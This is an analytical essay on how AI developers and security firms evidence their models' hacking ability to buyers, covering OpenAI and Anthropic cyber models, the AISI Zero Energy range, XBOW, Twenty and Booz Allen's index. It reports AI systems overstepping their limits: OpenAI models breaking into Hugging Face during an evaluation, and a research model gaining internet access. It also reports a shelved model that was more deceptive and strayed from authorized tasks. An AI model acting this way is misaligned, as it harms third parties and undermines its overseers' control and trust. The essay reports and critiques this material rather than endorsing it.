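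Mythos gave the White House a reason to talk to Anthropic again and gave individual agencies a reason to work around the dispute. But it did not win back the customer Anthropic had lost, the Defense Department's leadership, which kept moving away from the company. The NSA may never have stopped being a customer, since the military already had Claude when the dispute began.

Some commentators argue that Anthropic's own warnings brought on its troubles. A Lawfare writer advised the company to "shut up about how dangerous its models are", because governments do not like the prospect of a cyber apocalypse. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) listed getting on Trump's bad side and having people believe their hype as the two big risks for American AI companies.

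This argument can't explain the designation, which came before Mythos and concerned permitted uses. It fits the June order better, because the government's stated worry was that people could use Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Politics may have contributed, since the administration was already in a fight with Anthropic. But the government also asked OpenAI, which was not on the blacklist, to limit a release at first. This suggests that strong hacking ability was enough to attract controls, though the bad relationship may have made them harsher. The controls hurt Anthropic but lasted less than three weeks. Its access to senior officials and intelligence agencies began in April and continued at least until the order.

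### What Anthropic told investors

No price for the NSA's access is publicly known. Other Glasswing members received free credits at first, so the agency may have paid little or nothing for its early use. Anthropic later sought a stock market listing and published its prospectus on October 26. News coverage of what it told investors about the government has focused on the risks, not on what agencies pay.

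Direct government sales are probably a small part of Anthropic's business. In a filing on November 2, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune. At that rate, even if federal agencies paid Anthropic $500 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue.

A dispute with the government could cost far more than that by driving away other customers. Anthropic has said that government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It was seeking quick relief in court at the time, which gave it reason to present a large figure. NSO had a similar incentive when it warned that an injunction could put it out of business. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its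 revenue and cause disruption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have reason to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over any they leave out.

So far, the disputes have not stopped Anthropic from growing very fast. Fortune reported that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter. But the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown.

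Anthropic also told investors that the fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts, according to Nolan. Such caution would be reasonable, because in June everyone who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access because of a letter from the US government. Governments that bought Pegasus faced a similar risk that an Apple update would disable it.

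## OpenAI: restricted cyber models, outside tests and a real break-in

On April 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security customers that it had started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would give Mythos Preview to about fifty organizations it had chosen. OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), does not mention Anthropic. But OpenAI wrote there that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) directly compared the two companies' approaches. OpenAI was now focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them.

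### Selling fewer refusals

OpenAI's standard models refuse many requests about hacking, even from people whose job is to test their employer's defenses. Trusted Access relaxes these refusals for customers who verify their identity. Individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. By May 7, OpenAI offered three levels of access.

| Access level, May 2026 | What changes | Intended work |
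|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard refusals | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals, for vetted customers | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, checking fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stricter vetting and account controls | Authorized test attacks |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with requests about a publicly known flaw. The standard model refused to write an exploit. The Trusted Access version wrote one but would not try it on a running system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber used it successfully on a practice system. This staged demonstration is limited evidence of skill, because OpenAI had made the target vulnerable on purpose. But OpenAI wanted to show which requests each version would accept, which a customer can check within minutes of getting access.

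OpenAI also made modest claims for GPT-5.5-Cyber, writing that it was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and might not do better on every test. It advised most security teams to start with the less restricted product. Sellers in this market rarely steer customers away from their most exclusive product, so this advice makes the rest of the post more believable. In April, OpenAI had claimed more for an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, saying it had trained that model for additional security abilities, such as analyzing a program without its source code.

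The post also quotes executives from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. They praise the models' speed and value in general terms, and Intel's executive mostly looks forward to working with OpenAI. None of them says how many flaws the models found or how often they raised false alarms. Customers could learn far more about Mythos Preview from Mozilla's published bug reports. OpenAI's own best figure was that Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had "contributed to" more than 3,000 fixes of high or critical flaws. But the post does not list these fixes, and "contributed to" could mean anything from finding a flaw to helping write the fix.

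OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models for customers who don't let it keep records of their use, because it would be less likely to notice misuse. A company searching its own code might accept this, but some government customers may dislike it. An intelligence agency would be giving its supplier a record of what it was trying to break into, whereas according to NSO's documents, NSO staff could not see the data customers collected.

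Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let customers compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two models were at a similar level, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company. Epoch AI later put Mythos Preview ahead at writing exploits. Even so, AISI's result suggested that customers on OpenAI's longer list could get a model close in ability to the one Anthropic was offering to only a few.

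OpenAI's releases became more restricted over the summer. It initially limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On September 1 it said it would soon release a model called Astra to the public, but would at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic instead widened access in October, opening its program to more security teams at three levels of access. By then the two companies' offers looked much more alike than they had in April.

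### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The strongest outside evidence for OpenAI's models appeared on December 1, in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. The models' only goal was to take control of the research part of the network, and they received no help.

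| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would give the model a 92% success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same, though the result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. These tests are far better evidence of reliability than NSO's demonstration, which infected one phone in a meeting room.

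Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The median cost was about $11 an hour for use of the model alone, excluding the work of setting it up and checking what it did.

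AISI described several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which let them skip part of the attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

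Some differences worked against the models. Zero Energy was small and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in real companies and that attackers can often use. AISI also noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. But the lack of defenders matters a lot, because the median run took 15 hours, and a security team would have had that long to notice it.

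Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, found a smaller improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on challenges rated easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's ratings are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models. Irregular's test shows that GPT-6 Astra still often fails against real products, though a customer who read only AISI's result might think it could break into almost anything.

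### One result for regulators and customers

A model reaches the "Critical" threshold on OpenAI's scale of dangerous hacking ability if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch, and AISI concluded that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is close to the second criterion. Irregular's results bear more on the first, where the case for a Critical rating looks weaker.

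The rating is a warning that may lead regulators to restrict the model, but it can also attract security customers, because a company testing its own defenses may want a model that can take over a well-defended network. So a developer with a restricted product has less reason than most manufacturers to play down its dangers, and some reason to exaggerate them. If OpenAI had built the range and reported the score itself, readers could reasonably have wondered how hard the range was.

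AISI gains nothing from a sale, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at its test, which shows that weaker models don't easily pass. This makes the result more credible, and therefore both valuable to a buyer and worrying to a regulator. SpecterOps may have a conflict of interest, since OpenAI lists it as a participant in Trusted Access. But to bias the result, it would have had to help build a range that stopped one OpenAI model in every attempt without stopping two others at all, which seems far-fetched.

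Still, regulators and customers need different information. A regulator wants to know the worst that could happen if safeguards failed or someone stole the model, so AISI was right to test it with safeguards off. Most customers will use the model with safeguards on. OpenAI reported in September that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that were designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would reassure a regulator, though about one request in twelve still got through. For a customer without special access, it means the product on sale will do much less than the one AISI tested. A team that mainly wants to find and fix flaws in its own code also learns little about false alarms from a test of taking over networks.

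AISI also depends on developers for access. OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before the model's release, but the June export-control order had cut off AISI's work on Anthropic's newest models. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models too. Until it publishes those results, customers can't use Zero Energy to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

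OpenAI had already unintentionally produced stronger evidence of its models' ability than any test could. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face was a real business that nobody had prepared for a demonstration. As with Pegasus infections found on journalists' phones, the seller could not have arranged the result to impress a customer.

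But a customer needs a hacking tool that attacks only its intended targets. The break-in was good evidence that the models were capable, but it also cast doubt on OpenAI's ability to control them. OpenAI said in late August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the company described Astra's abilities that month, it said Astra had not been involved.

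The day after OpenAI published its report on the break-in, it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell defenses against such attacks. The warning may well be right, and the break-in made it more believable, but it resembled the kind of message that Altman in April had called fear-based marketing.

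Several delays followed. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. These decisions had different immediate causes, so the break-in does not explain all of them.

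The delays probably lost OpenAI sales, but the gap was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of a finished model because it strayed outside its instructions. That decision may have reassured some customers, who had reason to fear such behavior after July.

The legal consequences may last longer. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on this. But OpenAI's statements to customers and the public could make it harder for the company to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. By April it had publicly rated GPT-5.4's hacking ability as "high", one of the reasons it gave for vetting users. Dilian's publicity for his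 van had worked against him in a similar way.

### A secret discovery in cryptography

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) both published a joint statement announcing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The public could check this claim even less than VUPEN's video, because the companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

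Governments had already confirmed part of this. On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement, which mentions recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He also distinguished it from a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published that Monday against the post-quantum standards.

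These confirmations carry weight because both agencies employ expert cryptographers and neither sells the models. But they are not fully independent of each other, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse also did not explain how anyone had checked it. The NSA had other reasons to urge speed, including a January 1 deadline in its own encryption rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

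The companies' own plans are further evidence that they found something. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. A company that had found nothing would be rushing an expensive job just for publicity. But both would have had to do the work eventually, and so far they have only promised to do it early.

People still tried to work out the details that had been withheld. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency had already preferred the alternatives in earlier guidance. He added that the public wording could not settle which of them was right. Miller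 had warned in 2007 that even a description of a flaw can reveal too much, and here experts were drawing conclusions from what was in effect a list of approved products.

The vagueness also made it hard to judge how serious the danger was. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, wrote "Do not ignore this" and told readers to assume that two of the most common types of encryption were affected. Shostack (2026) notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the joint statement in *The world is not ending* as part of an effort, coordinated with the government, to calm people down. That makes it an odd advertisement, but every government still learned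 from it that both companies had models capable of such work.

A customer can reasonably conclude that somebody made a real and important discovery. The claim that it came from testing the companies' models rests only on their word, and it is unclear from the statement how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. The customer also cannot tell which company has the better model or whether both found the same weakness.

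In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature method called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in enough detail for specialists to examine them. Publishing them was safe because neither affected any system in use.

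The companies could prove such an ability without revealing their method if a skeptic created new keys, kept the answers secret and asked the companies to work them out. The government may have done something like this in private. A public test would reveal which type of encryption was weak, and it would work only if the attack were already practical, which is in doubt given the companies' assurance about the immediate threat.

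Customers cannot buy this ability, because the models were unreleased and both companies say they are strengthening safeguards so that their commercial models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a company believes the statement, it should replace its old encryption, which it can do using public standards without buying from either developer. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

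## XBOW, Twenty and Booz Allen: a leaderboard, closed contracts and a contractor's index

In June 2025 XBOW, a startup that sells automated security testing to companies, announced that its AI system ranked first in the United States on HackerOne. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and often pay for good reports. XBOW had tested the system on other companies' live websites and let those companies judge what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, withheld the details that would have let the public check their discovery in cryptography.

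### How XBOW reached the top

HackerOne's leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, according to The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025). Hackers earn reputation by reporting vulnerabilities, and they earn more for more important ones. A hacker can therefore reach the top by reporting a few serious vulnerabilities or many modest ones. Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so two-thirds were medium or low.

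XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* also gives the outcomes of its system's reports, which few sellers in this market would publish. XBOW says the system submitted nearly 1,060, but the listed outcomes add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 | 12% |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
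| "Informative", meaning that no action was needed | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Companies had accepted 433 reports, or 49% of those they had decided on. That figure understates the reports' value to a customer testing its own website, because a duplicate report usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Counting duplicates raises the share to 72%. Some "informative" reports also described real flaws of a kind that the company's rules excluded.

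Either figure is respectable for software working on unfamiliar live systems, but XBOW claimed more. It wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real problem that needed action. This is an overstatement, but unusually, readers can correct it from the same page, where XBOW lists 158 reports that companies had not yet decided on and another 245 in which they had found nothing to act on.

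XBOW also wrote that its system "requires no human input". But its security team reviewed every finding before submitting it, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. Staff also helped work out what each program allowed. One program that barred automatic scanners removed XBOW. Futurism's Al-Sibai remarked that claims of full autonomy often turn out to be more complicated.

XBOW did not publish how many findings its reviewers rejected. If they rejected 1,000 false alarms, for example, the share of the system's findings that companies accepted would fall from 41% to about 21%, and a customer would be paying for the reviewers as much as for the AI. XBOW's automated checks, which confirm whether a suspected flaw really has the claimed effect, should have kept the number of rejections down. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of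 XBOW recommends such checks because he thinks people have good reason "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

The ranking is much better evidence than a staged demonstration, because XBOW didn't control the websites or the verdicts. But XBOW did choose its targets, using software it built to pick the ones most likely to be worth the effort from the hundreds of thousands available on HackerOne. It did not report how many it searched without finding anything. A customer has only its own systems to test, and they may be much harder to break into than the ones XBOW picked, but the customer can find out with a trial.

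XBOW published its account of the ranking on June 24, 2025. The same day, according to its blog index, it announced a $75 million investment round under the title "Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights". The investors must have committed their money before the announcement, so the publicity did not persuade them, though they may have watched the system climb the ranking. XBOW (2025) reported in August that the system had reached first place worldwide, just before Black Hat, a major security conference. The company already had paying customers, and its June post ended with an address for requesting a demonstration. The number of new customers the ranking brought in is not public.

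### Twenty's customers came before its publicity

Twenty, a startup in Arlington, Virginia, builds AI tools that help US military hackers break into foreign networks. According to Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025), its founders named it after the Double-Cross System, a British counter-espionage operation in World War II, and also write the name as XX.

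Twenty started in 2024 and won its two known contracts in the summer of 2025. One, with US Cyber Command, is worth up to $12.6 million, though the command may end up paying much less. The other is a $240,000 research contract with the Navy. Griffin (2026), in *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers*, took both figures from federal contracting records. Twenty won both contracts before it came out of stealth, which it did that November, according to Janney (2026), in *Arlington cyber warfare startup raises $100M, reaches unicorn status*.

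These customers could judge the company by its founders' careers. Several founders were military hackers, and Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development* (2026) adds that several, including the chief executive, Joe Lin, had held senior posts at Palo Alto Networks. A military buyer can ask former colleagues what the founders were like to work with, but can't do the same for an anonymous exploit seller. Still, someone good at breaking into networks may not be good at building software that lets others do it.

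Twenty's staff almost certainly need security clearances for this work, but a clearance shows only that the government trusts someone with secrets, not that their product works. Cyber Command may well have tested the software privately before signing, and the Navy's small contract could have served as a trial. No public account describes such a test, so outsiders can't tell whether the tools passed one or how hard it was.

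In June 2026 Twenty raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises $100M Series B* (2026) quotes two of the investors at length. Jonathan Turner of Accel, which led the round, calls the team "unmatched". Colin Anderson of Friends & Family Capital says he first backed Lin and his team nearly a decade ago. Both praise how quickly the company reached "operational relevance", but neither describes anything the software has done. The phrase could mean anything from regular use against foreign networks to a promising pilot.

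Lin called the round "extraordinary validation". The investors risked their own money, which shows that they believed in the company. But they may not have known much about the product's performance, because results from classified operations may be off limits to them. In-Q-Tel, an early backer that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, was better placed than most to know what those agencies needed. The other investors may have been betting mainly on the founders and on Washington's growing interest in offensive hacking.

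Twenty's $1 billion valuation was about 78 times the maximum value of its two known contracts. It probably has others. Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has contracts with the military and the intelligence community, but Lin would not give details. In July, Khosla Ventures invested another $30 million at a $1.2 billion valuation, according to Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures* (2026).

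Twenty is secretive, but it can advertise its purpose without revealing anything about its tools. Most security startups market defense, whereas Lin told Axios that "we were founded to industrialize cyber warfare".

The timing has also helped. In August the White House issued a memorandum on private companies' part in government-authorized offensive operations (Baccio, 2026, *Is Cyber missing the Marque?*). A month later Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what its forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Agencies that are short of tools have more reason to risk using a young supplier. Hacking Team took a similar risk when it was short of exploits, and it got both excellent Flash exploits from Toropov and what seems to have been a complete fake.

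### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, attracted attention with the hacking ability of other companies' products. On September 2, 2026, it released Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks nine American and nine Chinese AI models as attackers. Each model's score on the Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two others:

Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain score) ÷ 2

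The vulnerability research score measures how well a model finds flaws in finished software without seeing its source code. Booz Allen tested models on a small program in which it had planted a flaw and a large library in real use with a genuine one. The kill chain score measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack on a company-style network, from looking around to taking full control. The model started some runs with an employee's login details and others with nothing. Booz Allen based the scores on the network's own logs rather than the models' claims.

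| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between computers |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between computers |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
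| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Getting in |
| Qwen3-Coder (China) | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Averaging the two scores mixes abilities that customers want for different reasons. Muse Spark and Kimi K3 tie at 38, but Kimi K3 scored nearly twice as high at finding flaws. Muse Spark sometimes took over the network, which Kimi K3 never did. A company checking its own software would prefer Kimi K3, and one testing its network would prefer Muse Spark.

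Booz Allen writes that only Claude Mythos can carry out a complete attack, although four models reached full control. This puzzled the security writer Adrian Sanabria, who concluded in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that a model apparently has to succeed reliably to get full marks, and that the others succeeded only occasionally. This rule is sensible, and many sellers in this market blur the difference between occasional and reliable success. But Booz Allen did not publish how many times it ran each test. It reports that Mythos took control "in every attempt" when given login details, which would be much stronger evidence of reliability after thirty attempts than after three.

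The results for finding flaws are harder to follow. Booz Allen writes that all nine leading models it accessed through their developers' online services scored zero on the genuine flaw, but also that Anthropic's best models identified the flaw and that Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out the contradiction and suggests that the zero might refer to the scoring, not to every attempt. Or perhaps Mythos was not one of the nine.

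The planted flaw raises a similar problem. Models of every kind supposedly did almost perfectly on it, yet eight of the 18 have a vulnerability research score of exactly zero. Either the planted flaw didn't count toward that score, or those eight did badly on it, or a zero means that Booz Allen never gave them the test. If they weren't tested, their places near the bottom would partly reflect missing data.

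### What a bare model leaves out

Booz Allen tested the models without a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and keeps it working on a task. It also tested Claude Sonnet with a harness and found that Sonnet then "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web identified this Sonnet as the model in 15th place and wrote that the harness had closed a 67-point gap. That claim goes further than Booz Allen, which gave no score for Sonnet with the harness and did not say whether the harness made it better at finding flaws.

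Even so, the finding makes the ranking less useful to buyers, who would normally use a model with a harness. It also supports Stanislav Fort of AISLE, who had argued about Mythos Preview that the system around a model matters as much as the model. Booz Allen drew the same conclusion and warned against judging models on their own, although its ranking does exactly that.

Booz Allen revised the table on September 9, and by Sanabria's reading OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in getting full marks for its attacks. Booz Allen put the new results in an addendum and left the original report unchanged. By October 28 the index covered 30 models and Claude Opus 5 was first, according to Booz Allen (2026). Opus 5 had taken full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without login details.

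In the October update, Booz Allen also marked models that refused to attack. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused because the firm lacked special accounts with their developers or the developers offered none. A low rank can therefore mean that a model is weak or that Booz Allen lacked such an account. A buyer with approved access can't use a low rank of the second kind to judge the model's ability.

Independent tests support some of the results. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's Zero Energy range, and Booz Allen had ranked the two models in the same order about three months earlier. There is less support for the firm's forecast that most of the 18 models would manage complete attacks within six months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,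 when AISI ran its tests. That lag fits the forecast for the strongest of the trailing models, but gives little reason to expect complete attacks from a model that scored 9. By late October, with four months of the forecast left, three of the 30 models had managed complete attacks.

### Guile, launched the same day

The press release for the index also introduced Vellox Labs Guile, which Booz Allen (2026) describes as a "Counter AI" system that disrupts AI attackers by controlling what they see and trust. The first of the report's three main recommendations is to "aggressively implement counter-AI approaches today". The other two are binding deadlines for power companies, hospitals and similar operators to prove they can withstand AI attacks, and a national program to test AI models continuously. The firm also wants the United States to develop AI for offensive operations faster.

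A contractor with Booz Allen's skills could bid for nearly all of this work. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* covered an earlier Booz Allen report that made a related case, concluding that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had adopted it for defense. Booz Allen's commercial interest doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and many people with nothing to sell would agree with some of them.

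The conflict of interest is less visible in the scoring. Booz Allen gains nothing if Claude beats Grok, so it has little reason to favor one model. It does gain if AI attackers in general look dangerous, but several of its choices made them look weaker. It gave the models no harness, though it believed this understated the risk. It relied on logs, and it reported that most models stalled before taking control. It also wrote that the models' trouble with genuine flaws gives defenders "valuable time".

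Booz Allen's sales interest shows more in how it describes its results. The firm writes that its testing found "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but the American models in its table average 38 points and the Chinese ones 19. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese group includes several small models and the two best Chinese models scored about as well as the fourth-best American one. Still, Mythos was far ahead of all of them, and in October the firm itself called flaw-finding a "clear U.S. advantage". A reader who believed the two countries were level would feel more urgency than the scores justify.

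Booz Allen also calls the test network "defended". It had intrusion sensors, which the firm used to verify results, but Sanabria assumed that no security controls or active defenders were trying to stop the attacks. He also wanted cost figures, since a working attack that costs tens of thousands of dollars would put off many criminals. AISI was open about both points when it published its Zero Energy results.

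The weakest claim is the one that most directly helps to sell Guile. Booz Allen writes that in its own testing, counter-AI methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95%. The firm does not say how often attacks succeeded without these methods, which models attacked, how many attempts it made, or whether any attacker expected to be deceived. The Next Web pointed out that nobody has independently verified the figure. In the same report, Booz Allen asks the government to judge AI models by demonstrated performance, "not vendor claims or static benchmarks", a standard that customers could reasonably apply to Guile.

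Booz Allen is one of several firms that measure AI attackers. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) mentions new tests from Irregular, the security company Wiz and Vals AI. For a firm that sells defenses, an index has an advantage over a single demonstration because the firm can publish again whenever a new model comes out.

### What the Army asked for

In August 2026 the US Army asked companies for AI agents under Project Griffin, a pilot program to defend its networks. The agents are meant to read data from the Army's many sensors and respond to intruders faster than human analysts can. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, describes the requirements:

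- The system must tell real threats from false alarms.
- It must keep a complete record of every action it takes.
- Administrators must be able to set how confident it has to be before it acts.
- They need a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo actions already taken.
- It must work with the security software that the Army already has.

None of these requirements is about breaking into anything, and an impressive attack would be no evidence for most of them. XBOW's ranking is some evidence about false alarms, but on websites, not in an army's sensor data. Booz Allen's index doesn't measure control. A demonstration of hacking could even count against a seller. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called the Hugging Face break-in a "reality check" and worried that badly secured agents would give attackers another way in.

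Sok also told companies that the Army would object if a pilot "looks great" and the cost then balloons, which can happen because AI agents can use a great many tokens. This expense is hard to see in a small demonstration. To take an invented figure, an agent that costs $50 a day on one test network would cost about $18 million a year on a thousand networks of the same size.

The Army received more than 100 submissions and chose two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a large technology supplier. The two awards total $2.6 million, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). Cyber Command's contract with Twenty could be worth nearly five times that total.

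The Army has not explained publicly why these two won, though officials praised commercial companies in general for their speed. Keith Linenberger of World Wide Technology wrote that his company would connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use, and that it was doing similar work for the Air Force. This suggests that experience with military systems helped, though he was promoting his employer. Amazon sells access to Mythos Preview, and the model's reputation may have helped its bid, but there is no public evidence of that. Amazon is also one of the world's largest cloud providers, which would be reason enough to consider it.

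Demonstrations of hacking probably influenced the Army's decision to buy more than its choice of seller. Program officials said adversaries were using AI to attack faster, and earlier in the year 15 technology companies had war-gamed an attack by thousands of autonomous agents at the Pentagon. Evidence that AI can hack well strengthens the case for spending on defense, but the money can go to a company that has never demonstrated an attack. In such a market, it makes sense for Booz Allen to warn about everyone's models while offering its own defense.

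The pilot lets the Army test both suppliers on its own terms for a modest price. The Army is also learning to build such systems. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire network protection team of AI agents. Staff who have built agents themselves should be harder to impress with a good demonstration.

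## What the cases share, and whether the market rewards building or overstating

Many buyers in this market have had much less evidence than the US Army will have after its pilot. The table lists what each seller showed and whether its claim held up.

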